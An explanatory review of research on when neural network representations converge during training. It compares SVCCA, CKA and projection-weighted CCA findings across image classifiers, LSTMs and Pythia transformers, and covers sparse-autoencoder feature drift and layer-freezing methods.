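# Do neural representations converge early in training? The first claims and the later evidence

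## What it means for a representation to converge

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over many thousands of small steps. As the weights change, so do the values the network computes between input and output. Researchers who study representational convergence ask when in training these intermediate values reach their final form, and whether separate networks reach the same form.

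Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and looked for parts that matched across the copies. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared a single network's layers at many points in training with the same layers at the end, and reported that layers near the input reached their final form first. Later researchers studied language models, and examined the individual properties of text that a model detects instead of whole layers.

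Do a neural network's internal representations settle early in training, and do they settle layer by layer, starting from the input? When studies of whole layers and studies of single features give different times for this, do the findings conflict, do they concern different quantities, or do they depend on the method of measurement?

### Activations, representations and checkpoints

A neural network consists of layers of units. For a given input, each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the output of the previous layer. The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector.

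One such vector describes the response to a single photograph or word. To describe the layer itself, Raghu and colleagues fixed a set of *m* inputs and recorded every unit's output for each one. Each unit is then described by a list of *m* numbers, and the layer by the space those lists span. Here, a layer's representation means its activations over a fixed set of inputs. Because the inputs are fixed, any change in the activations must come from the weights. To measure that change, researchers run the same inputs through two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and compare the results.

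Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up in a table, and each layer adds its output to it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines the stream after the last layer as the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs. In Pythia-410M, a small model used throughout this research, the vector has 1,024 entries and 24 layers add to it.

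### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single units are hard to follow through training because one unit can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that the network represents more properties of its input, which researchers call features, than it has units. It therefore gives each feature a direction in activation space, which is a combination of many units.

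A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding these directions. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features out of a large dictionary. In a slightly simplified form of the equations that Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) give in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, the encoder computes how active feature *i* is:

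$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the active features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the model's activation vector at one token position, and **x̂** is its reconstruction. The vector **w**ᵢ holds the encoder weights for feature *i*, and its dot product with the input is large when the input contains the pattern that the feature detects. The encoder subtracts a learned offset vector **b**, and the decoder adds it back. The number *c*ᵢ raises or lowers the feature's activation threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature below its threshold is inactive. *F* is the number of features in the dictionary. The vector **d**ᵢ, usually scaled to length one, is the decoder direction that feature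 *i* adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

Training minimises the squared error between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty of λ times the sum of all the *f*ᵢ, which discourages using many features at once. Bricken and colleagues used this method to split a layer of 512 units into 4,096 features. In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the 32 strongest features at each position.

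A feature's firing pattern is the set of inputs that activate it and how strongly each one does. This pattern depends on the model's activations and the encoder. The decoder direction is a separate set of parameters, and training can change the firing pattern and the decoder direction by different amounts.

Training the dictionary also introduces variation. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, as He and colleagues point out, so feature 17 at one checkpoint may not correspond to feature 17 at the next. Researchers address this by starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE, by matching features across checkpoints after training, or by training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on all the checkpoints together.

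### Four claims behind one word

Raghu and colleagues used "converge" to mean that a layer comes to resemble its own final state. Researchers test this by scoring the similarity between the layer's representation at a checkpoint and its representation at the end of training. Two layers can hold the same information in different coordinates, so the usual scores ignore certain changes instead of simply subtracting one representation from the other. SVCCA ignores any invertible linear transformation of the directions it keeps, while CKA, a later score, ignores only rotation and uniform scaling.

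A claim about a feature's firing pattern is narrower. It says that the feature has come to fire on the same inputs as it will at the end. Stecher and colleagues test this over 20,000 token positions with the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_s \big(a_t(s) - \bar a_t\big)\big(a_T(s) - \bar a_T\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a_t(s) - \bar a_t\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a_T(s) - \bar a_T\big)^2}}$$

where *a*ₜ(*s*) is the feature's activation at position *s* under checkpoint *t*, *T* is the final checkpoint, and a bar marks the average over all positions. A value of 1 means that the activations rise and fall together, and 0 means no linear relation. The overall level drops out, so a feature that fires twice as hard on everything still scores 1. Xu and colleagues used a looser test. They read the contexts in which a feature fired most strongly, and called it "formed" once it had a stable meaning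 that lasted to the end. That depends on the reader's judgement and leaves the weaker activations unexamined.

A feature's direction can also stop changing. The measure here is the cosine similarity between its decoder direction at checkpoint *t* and its final one:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_t, \mathbf{d}_T) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_T}{\|\mathbf{d}_t\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_T\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A change in direction is called directional drift. Whether a cosine is low depends on the width of the model, since two random directions in *D* dimensions typically have a cosine about 1/√*D* away from zero. With 1,024 dimensions that is 0.03, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates poor agreement but is far above chance.

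Convergence can also mean that independently trained networks come to resemble one another. Li and colleagues tested this by correlating the activations of each unit in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best-matched pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some units had close counterparts and others did not. Bricken and colleagues similarly compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from two transformers trained with different random seeds. The median correlation between a feature and its nearest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for units.

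The evidence for whole layers is more contested. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider layers can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated, and that searching many pairs of layers for the best match also inflates the score. They corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled inputs. Most of the apparent convergence among larger models then disappeared under global measures such as CKA, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute that the remaining agreement is only local. They linked all the inputs into the shortest possible tree and found that larger models also agree increasingly on its links, though much less on the distances. Both papers compared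 models by capability rather than by training time. The width effect matters less when a layer is compared with its own final state, because its width never changes, but it could still raise a wide layer's score above a narrow one's.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) followed copies of a model through training in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared the copies' outputs, not their representations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The copies grew more alike between about step 16 and step 256, then less alike until about step 2,000, then slowly more alike again, though the smallest models hardly recovered. Each model's predictions improved throughout, so runs can become less alike even while each one makes steady progress.

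### One feature at three checkpoints

An invented example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a feature detects legal terms by the end of training. Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) lists legal language among the properties that the SAE recovered. The table gives the feature's activation on six tokens at three checkpoints, along with its decoder direction, simplified to three dimensions instead of a thousand.

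| | Step 512 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plaintiff | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| statute | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| verdict | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| river | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoder direction | (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Correlation with final firing pattern | 0.07 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Cosine with final direction | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

At step 512 the feature activates most strongly on "river", and neither measure shows any similarity to its final state. By step 10,000 it is recognisably a legal feature, with a correlation of 0.96, but most of the change in its direction is still to come. These numbers are invented and could just as easily show the opposite, with a feature keeping its direction from early on while the inputs that activate it shift from court cases to contracts.

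We can't tell from either row what a layer-level score would be. If every firing pattern stayed the same after step 10,000 and every decoder direction in the dictionary turned by the same rotation, the distances between the rebuilt activation vectors would not change. CKA on those vectors would be 1, even though every feature had changed direction. If only this one feature among thousands changed direction, the layer's score would barely change.

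A second network, trained from another random start, may have a legal feature of its own. The two features' firing patterns can be compared directly, since both are lists of activations on the same tokens. Comparing their directions requires aligning the two spaces first, because each network has its own arbitrary coordinates and a cosine between unaligned directions carries little information. This is much less of a problem for checkpoints from a single run, because each set of weights grows out of the one before. Features that fire on the same tokens may still affect the output differently. Bricken and colleagues found two features, both firing on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, whose activations correlated at 0.98 while their direct effects on next-token scores correlated negatively. They attributed the negative correlation mostly to noise on tokens that were implausible anyway.

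### Why so much of the evidence comes from Pythia

These studies need checkpoints saved during training, but most developers release only the final weights. Xu and colleagues surveyed the open model families and found no public intermediate checkpoints for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Selected researchers could get OPT's intermediate checkpoints on request.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each run lasts 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, about 300 billion tokens in all. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps to the end.

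Other model families have more checkpoints than Pythia. Xu and colleagues count 609 for Stanford's replication of GPT-2 and about 1,454 for OLMo. Pythia's advantage is that its models of different sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between two of them at step 10,000 cannot come from the training data. The order is also public, and He and colleagues used it to train four new 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens, changing only the learning-rate settings. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five sizes, and Fehlauer and colleagues compared these models. The suite is still in regular use. *LensLapse* (2026), a browser tool for exploring how predictions develop during training, runs on Pythia checkpoints.

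Relying on one suite of models, Pythia, limits the evidence. Xu and colleagues drew their main results from Pythia-410M, and Stecher and colleagues worked with the 160M and 410M models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which also covers the OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, leaves out every Pythia model below 410M because of poor performance. Pythia's checkpoints are also sparse in places. Between steps 256 and 2,000, where Fehlauer and colleagues saw the copies diverge sharply, there are only four checkpoints, including those two. Part of that range falls within the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising to its peak, and Fehlauer and colleagues caution that this could distort the picture of early training.

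## Image networks in 2017: lower layers settle first

The claim that layers settle in order, starting from the input, comes from experiments on small image classifiers. Raghu and colleagues used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to compare each layer during training with its final state, so their result depends on which changes SVCCA detects.

### How SVCCA compares two layers

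SVCCA treats a layer as the subspace spanned by its units' responses to a fixed set of *m* images. This subspace contains every list of *m* numbers that a weighted sum of those responses can produce. Suppose a layer has two units that output *u* and *v* at one checkpoint, and *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* at the end of training. Both units have changed, but each pair of outputs can be computed from the other, so the subspace is the same and SVCCA measures no change.

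Two subspaces usually overlap only in part. SVCCA measures the overlap in two steps. In the first step, it applies a singular value decomposition to each layer, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the layer's variance they explain. It keeps only the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance.

The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method. It looks for one weighted sum **a** of the directions kept from layer *X*, and one weighted sum **b** of those kept from layer *Y*, that correlate as strongly as possible over the images:

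$$\rho_1 = \max_{\mathbf{a},\,\mathbf{b}} \frac{\mathbf{a}^\top \Sigma_{XY}\,\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{a}^\top \Sigma_{XX}\,\mathbf{a}}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{b}^\top \Sigma_{YY}\,\mathbf{b}}}$$

Here Σ with two equal subscripts is the covariance matrix within a layer, and Σ with different subscripts is the covariance between the layers. CCA then finds the best second pair that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, until the smaller layer has no directions left. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations:

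$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{\min(k_X, k_Y)} \sum_i \rho_i$$

where *k* is the number of directions kept from each layer. A score of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one.

Raghu and colleagues use an example to explain why the first step is needed. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B but carry other useful information in C. CCA alone finds 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C, even though A captures all the useful information in B and only a quarter of that in C. If the noise is faint, truncation cuts B to about 50 directions and leaves C at 200, which exposes the difference.

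Suppose two checkpoints of a 200-unit layer share 50 strong directions, and each also has 150 directions of faint, unrelated noise. CCA alone gives 50 correlations of 1 and 150 near zero, which average about 0.25. Truncation removes the noise directions before CCA is applied, which raises the average to 1.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether a network could still classify accurately using only a few of a layer's directions. They restricted the output of a 512-unit layer to the 25 directions that best matched a second, separately trained network. The classifier kept nearly all its accuracy without retraining.

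Comparing convolutional layers in image networks also requires choosing what counts as a unit. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter across all positions make up a channel. To compare a layer with itself at another point in training, Raghu and colleagues suggest treating each channel as one unit and each position in each image as a separate input. To compare two different layers, they treat every position in every channel as a separate unit.

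### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The two networks in the main experiment learned to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was a plain convolutional network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers below the output. The other was a residual network, in which skip connections carry a layer's output past the layers above it. Raghu and colleagues took each network at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training and compared every layer with every layer of the finished network, producing a grid of similarity scores each time. They also plotted, separately for each network, how similar each layer was to its own final state, step by step through training.

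In both networks, the layers near the input approached their final state sooner. Raghu and colleagues qualify this "bottom-up convergence", writing that networks "broadly converge bottom up" and that the lower layers appear to settle first "with the exception of the very top layers". The abstract omits both qualifications. The top layers are probably an exception because the labels fix what the output layer must compute. In an appendix, Raghu and colleagues compared two networks trained from different starting weights and again found the first and last layers similar, with the differences concentrated in the middle.

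All of this evidence is in plots. Raghu and colleagues give no table of scores and set no threshold at which a layer counts as converged, so a reader cannot tell how much earlier one layer settled than another. They tested two architectures on one image dataset and included one plot for a recurrent language model. The published grids are labelled "Weighted SVCCA scale", but the paper defines only the unweighted average. In the residual network, skip connections make layers resemble the ones before them, so the curves for neighbouring layers are not independent measurements.

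Some of the ordering follows from how networks are built. Layer 5 computes its output from the output of layer 4, so if layer 4 is still changing, layer 5's representation changes too, unless changes in its own weights happen to cancel the difference. A lower layer has fewer changing layers beneath it, so the opposite order would be more surprising.

### Freeze Training

If the lower layers finish early, updating them until the end wastes computation. Raghu and colleagues proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one at a time from the bottom. In a network with *L* layers, layer *i* stops learning after a fraction *i*/*L* of the run. In an eight-layer network trained for 160,000 steps, layer 1 freezes at step 20,000, layer 3 freezes at step 60,000, and layer 8 trains to the end. For the residual network, they froze whole blocks of layers on the same kind of schedule.

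The saving comes from the backward pass, which starts from the error at the output and works down through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. It can stop when it reaches the frozen layers. The forward pass still has to run through everything. Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, proposed a similar method in the same year and estimated the saving by assuming that the two passes cost the same:

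$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (1 + t_i)\,c_i}{\sum_i 2c_i}$$

where *c*ᵢ is the cost of a forward pass through layer *i* and *t*ᵢ is the fraction of training before it freezes. For eight equally expensive layers on the schedule above, the average *t*ᵢ is 9/16 and the saving is 7/32, or about 22%.

Raghu and colleagues report that freezing also raised accuracy on test images in both networks. They averaged the curves over ten runs but gave no figure for the gain. They liken the effect to early stopping, which ends training before a network fits the quirks of its training images. The gain is slightly odd for the convergence claim, because if layer 3 had finished at three eighths of training, freezing it then would have changed nothing. An improvement implies that the layer would otherwise have kept changing and become worse. Freeze Training is evidence that the lower layers are good enough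 early on, which is a weaker claim than that they have stopped changing.

Later results with freezing have been mixed. On CIFAR images, Brock and colleagues cut training time by up to 20%. Residual networks lost no accuracy, densely connected ones made up to 3% more test errors, and VGG, a design without skip connections, did not benefit. *Egeria* (2022) showed that freezing too early can lower final accuracy. *AutoFreeze* (2021) used SVCCA to show that lower layers also settle first when the language model BERT is fine-tuned, or trained further for a specific task, and froze layers from the bottom as their gradients steadied. *TimelyFreeze* (2026) compared methods for fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In one set-up, AutoFreeze raised training speed by 8% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while the newer method raised speed by 27% and lowered accuracy by 0.06 points. Frozen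 layers must still run in the forward pass unless their outputs are stored, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, calculate that outputs from the first block of a ResNet50 take up 21 times as much space as the images themselves. With compression they saved up to 24.4% of the computation and 48.4% of the memory. For language models that continue pre-training on new data, *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) recommends freezing the deep layers and training the shallow ones. This is compatible with the 2017 result, because the best layers to update in a trained model may not be the ones that settle last when a model is trained from scratch.

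### Do the lower layers start near the finish?

A layer can reach its final state early because it learns quickly or because it starts close to that state. There is a mathematical reason to suspect that the first layer starts close. Before the ReLU step, each of its filters computes a weighted sum of the pixel values in a small patch. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours contains 27 numbers, so any 27 filters with linearly independent weights can be combined to reproduce any other filter on that patch. They therefore span the same subspace whether their weights are random or trained, and CCA would give the untrained and trained layers a similarity of 1.

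SVCCA reduces this effect because truncating to 99% of the variance may keep different directions from each layer, and ReLU reduces it because it is not linear. Still, a first layer could score well before it has learned anything. Raghu and colleagues included untrained networks in their plots, so the starting scores are visible, but they did not discuss or correct for them. The useful measure would be how far each layer had moved from its starting score toward 1 by a given step, as a fraction of that distance.

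Later studies disagree about how much training changes the early layers. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found that training barely changed the similarity between the earliest convolutional layers of two networks, and in some cases reduced it. They attribute this to the nearly linear mapping that these layers compute even with random weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The early layers were similar across the two datasets and much less similar to those of untrained networks, which suggests that training had changed them substantially. Both teams used stricter similarity scores than SVCCA, so SVCCA's leniency cannot explain the disagreement. They also used different networks and treated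 image positions differently.

Even a layer that changes a lot may stop before it has finished learning. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several explanations for bottom-up convergence, some of which contradict each other. The loss may vary more smoothly with the weights of shallow layers, which would let them converge fast. Shallow layers may stay closer to their starting weights than deeper layers do. Or the gradients that reach the shallow layers may shrink as the loss falls, so that those layers stop changing whether or not they have finished learning. A similarity curve would flatten in all of these cases.

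### The 2019 criticism of CCA

Kornblith and colleagues proved that CCA, like every other score that is unaffected by invertible linear transformations, can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are test inputs. With *m* inputs, each unit is a vector in *m*-dimensional space, and *m* independent vectors span that whole space. Any two layers that wide therefore span the same space, so the score is the same whatever they compute.

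Convolutional layers easily reach this width if every position counts as a separate unit. The problem is smaller for the central 2017 result, which compares each layer with its own final state, because treating each channel as one unit then gives far more inputs than units. The problem is more serious where the grids compare different layers.

Their other objection concerns scale. CCA gives equal weight to every direction, so one that carries 30% of a layer's variance counts for no more than one that carries 0.1%. SVCCA removes the faintest directions but weights the survivors equally. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the size of a direction matters, because gradient descent tends to learn along high-variance directions first and because separately trained networks agree most on their largest directions. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. In its linear form,

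$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where *X* and *Y* hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input, one column per unit and each column's mean subtracted. The double bars with subscript *F* denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when the two layers agree about which inputs resemble each other. It works out as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each layer, in which each pair counts in proportion to the variance of both. Changes in faint directions can pull an SVCCA score down a long way and leave CKA almost untouched.

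Kornblith and colleagues tested which similarity scores could be trusted by training ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each score to find the most similar layer in another. With a good score, this should be the layer at the same depth. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time, excluding the output layer. SVCCA's average correlation gave the right layer 9.9% of the time, and a version using squared correlations did so 15.1% of the time. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. They also tried other truncation thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the layer structure.

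The failure does not occur in every kind of network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers trained to translate English into German, using the 12 sublayers of the part that reads the input sentence. Depending on where in the sublayer they took the activations, SVCCA's average correlation identified the right sublayer 76% to 90% of the time, and linear CKA 74% to 96%.

These results cast doubt on SVCCA comparisons between separately trained models, including the 2017 finding that their middle layers differ. They are weaker evidence about how a single network changes during training, which Kornblith and colleagues did not test. Scale could matter there too. If the upper layers keep more low-variance directions after truncation, and those directions keep changing, SVCCA would show late convergence even if the main directions had settled much earlier. Repeating the CIFAR-10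 experiment with CKA would help show whether the upper layers really converge late or only appear to under SVCCA.

### When separately trained networks become similar

Kapoor and colleagues studied the other sense of convergence: when two networks with different random starts become similar to each other. They trained pairs of each of four standard image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19) for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 80 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. An epoch is one pass through the training images. After each of the first ten epochs, they aligned each layer in one network with the same layer in its partner and measured the correlation between the aligned activations.

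They did this with three kinds of alignment. The most permissive allowed any linear map. The second, called Procrustes, allowed only rotations and reflections, and the strictest allowed only a reordering of the units. They used only the centre pixel of each channel to keep the calculation manageable, and they acknowledge that this may understate the similarity.

The networks reached nearly all their eventual similarity after one epoch, about 1% of training and well before accuracy levelled off. In the finished networks, similarity was highest near the input and declined with depth, though the deeper layers still scored above 0.5. Rotations aligned the representations almost as well as unrestricted linear maps. Compared with untrained pairs, training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the lower half of the network and by 494% in the upper half, so the lower layers had roughly 40%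 of their final similarity before training began, against 17% for the upper layers. This supports the suspicion that lower layers start closer to their final state, at least when the comparison is between networks.

The early plateau also appeared in a ResNet50 trained without labels and in vision transformers. In pairs of Pythia-160M language models, representational similarity peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens (around steps 4,000 to 5,000 of 143,000), then held steady or fell slightly. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the outputs of Pythia copies slowly grew more alike over that later period, so outputs can converge while representations do not.

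Kapoor and colleagues conclude that similar inputs and shared architecture cause most of the resemblance, and that the final solution to the task contributes little. The label-free network supports this well. The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears, because one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, and a network can learn a great deal about the task from those. The team did not measure when the similarity arose within the first epoch.

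None of this shows that a layer has reached its final state after one epoch, because two networks could be as similar at epoch 1 as at epoch 80 while both changed considerably in the same direction in between. It is easy to confuse convergence between networks with a layer's convergence to its final state. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) credits SVCCA with showing both strong similarity across starting weights and early convergence of the lower layers, even though the 2017 comparison of two sets of starting weights found clear differences in the middle of the network.

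An appendix by Kapoor and colleagues comes closer to the 2017 question. They compared checkpoints with a fully trained reference network and found that similarity rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off, except in the earliest layers, where it changed little throughout. They do not specify whether the reference came from the same run. They also had only one checkpoint per epoch, and most of the rise was over by the first measurement, so the results cannot show whether similarity rose in the lower layers before the upper ones.

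The result puts most of the change far earlier in training than the 2017 grids did, where Raghu and colleagues could still see layers settling at 35% and 75% of training. The choice of score may explain some of the difference. High-variance directions dominate a Procrustes alignment, whereas SVCCA weights lower-variance directions equally, so slow changes in minor directions would show up mainly in SVCCA. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their plateau could reflect the limits of their measures, which may miss later changes that matter for the task.

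## Recurrent language models: the same order, with a complication

Raghu and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers but included one language model, and two studies in 2018 looked at language models more closely. All three studies used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in almost all language modelling, so these results may not carry over to current models. They still matter here because one of the studies found two layers settling in the opposite order.

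An LSTM reads a text one word at a time. At each word, a layer updates two vectors that it carries forward: a cell state, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state, which is its output. In a stacked LSTM, each layer takes the hidden state of the layer below as its input. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, used a model with two such layers. At the word in position *t*, layer ℓ computes

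$$s^{\ell}_t = \mathrm{LSTM}_{\ell}\big(h^{\ell-1}_t,\; s^{\ell}_{t-1}\big), \qquad \ell = 1, 2$$

where *s* stands for the layer's two vectors together and *h* for its hidden state alone. The first layer's input, *h*⁰, is the word's embedding. A final step turns *h*² into a probability for every possible next word. The embedding depends only on the current word, while *h*¹ and *h*² depend on all the words so far.

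When researchers compare checkpoints of these models, they treat each word position in the test text as one input. The hidden state also changes from word to word within a text, but the weights stay fixed, so these changes are unrelated to convergence during training.

### The Penn Treebank plot

Raghu and colleagues trained a stacked LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of newspaper text. They used SVCCA to compare each layer during training with the same layer at the end of training. The lower layers converged faster than the upper ones, as in the image networks.

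The evidence consists of one plot in an appendix, a caption and a sentence in the conclusion. Saphra and Lopez say the model has five layers. Saphra's later review of the field, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (2021), describes this experiment and the next as tangential to papers about image networks.

### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, criticized SVCCA, the 2017 method, for giving equal weight to every direction it keeps. They compared each layer during training with its own final state and looked at the individual correlations instead of the average. In an image network and in LSTMs trained on two text collections, many directions were still changing well after performance had levelled off.

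They then checked whether the directions that settle early remain stable. They compared a layer at an early checkpoint with the same layer halfway through training, and picked out the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The best-matched directions remained stable through the rest of training. The worst-matched ones quickly lost their correlation with the layer, apart from a spike at the halfway point caused by the selection method.

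Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network learns the directions its task needs by midway through training, and that the rest are mostly noise. Their evidence for calling the rest noise was that these directions kept changing while performance did not. Raghu and colleagues had earlier found some more direct evidence when they removed most of a layer's directions and lost almost no accuracy.

This makes the date of a layer's convergence partly a matter of definition. If most of the 200 directions in a layer are unstable but unimportant, the plain average will stay low long after the layer has finished the useful part of its learning. Morcos and colleagues therefore replaced the plain average with a weighted one. CCA produces pairs of matched directions with correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. The weight of direction *i* depends on how much of the layer's original output it accounts for:

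$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sum_j \big|\langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{z}_j \rangle\big|, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k \tilde\alpha_k}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i$$

Here **z**ⱼ lists the outputs of unit *j* over all the inputs, and **v**ᵢ lists the values of direction *i* over the same inputs, scaled to length one. A direction that overlaps strongly with many units gets a large weight. If 50 of a layer's 200 directions match perfectly and the rest do not match at all, the plain average is 0.25, but the projection-weighted score is 0.9 if those 50 carry 90% of the weight.

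Morcos and colleagues tested the method on artificial pairs of 200-unit layers that shared a known number of directions, from 20 to 199, with fainter, unrelated noise in the rest. As the proportion of noise grew, the plain average increasingly underestimated the similarity. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted score changed least.

The weights come from only one of the two representations, so swapping the two can change the score. The score measures how much of the finished layer is already in place if the weights come from the final state, and how much of the earlier layer survives if they come from the earlier checkpoint. The method also partly addresses the objection Kornblith and colleagues raised a year later, that CCA ignores the size of each direction. It does not fix the other problem they identified, which affects layers with at least as many units as there are test inputs.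 That problem does not arise for these language models, because the test text has far more word positions than a layer has units.

### Bottom-up convergence in LSTMs

Morcos and colleagues trained their language models using published LSTM code with its settings unchanged. They trained shallow networks on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text about twice as large, and a deeper network on WikiText-2. In both shallow networks, the layers nearer the input reached their final state before the layers above them. The deeper network showed a similar pattern.

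The result for the deeper network changed noticeably with the plain average, and Morcos and colleagues took this as a sign that the weighted average works better. That argument is partly circular, because showing a pattern more clearly makes a method more accurate only if the pattern is real. Cosine and Euclidean distance, two cruder measures that compare activations directly without aligning them, give the pattern better support. Both also showed the lower layers settling first, though with much more noise.

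In the LSTMs, giving minor directions less weight made the bottom-up order clearer. It should have made the order less clear if the upper layers only appeared to settle late because their minor directions kept changing, which was the doubt about the 2017 image experiment. This result doesn't resolve that doubt for image networks, which would need the same test.

All of this evidence comes from small datasets. Saphra compared using the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 to testing an image method on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. Small datasets may affect when representations converge, as well as how good the model is, because the network sees the same sentences many times.

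### A larger model settles in the opposite order

Saphra and Lopez trained their two-layer LSTM on more than 227 million words of English Wikipedia for 50 epochs and saved its activations at the end of each epoch. When they repeated the 2017 comparison with SVCCA, the first recurrent layer converged slightly *after* the second.

They suggest that the larger dataset explains the difference, since it gives the model enough training in the first few epochs. The dataset's size also affects what the measurements can detect. The model processed 40 sequences of 35 words in each update, so one epoch took about 162,000 updates and covered more text than 200 passes through the Penn Treebank. If the first layer was ahead early in that epoch but not by the end, the comparison would not show it.

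There are at least two other possible explanations for the reversal. First, the network had only two recurrent layers, so its second layer was also its top one, and it had no middle layers in which to look for the pattern. Raghu and colleagues had already made an exception for the top layers of their image networks. Second, Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA without projection weighting, and Morcos and colleagues had found that the unweighted average could change the result for an LSTM. Nobody in these studies reran the Wikipedia model with the weighted score, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

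The second layer could settle while its input is still changing if its weights give little importance to some directions in the first layer's output. Changes along those directions would barely affect the second layer, but SVCCA would still count them in full when scoring the first layer.

### Comparing a language model with taggers

Saphra and Lopez's main experiment used similarity to find out when a language model learns particular facts about language, such as whether a word is a noun. They trained separate LSTMs, called taggers, to predict these facts, and compared the language model's layers with the corresponding layers of the finished taggers.

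A tagger reads the same words as the language model but predicts the next word's tag instead of the word itself. After "these cats", a part-of-speech tagger should predict a verb, because the next word is "live". If the language model also represents the next word's part of speech, its hidden states should resemble the tagger's. Saphra and Lopez compared the two models' embedding layers, and compared each of the language model's recurrent layers with the tagger's single recurrent layer.

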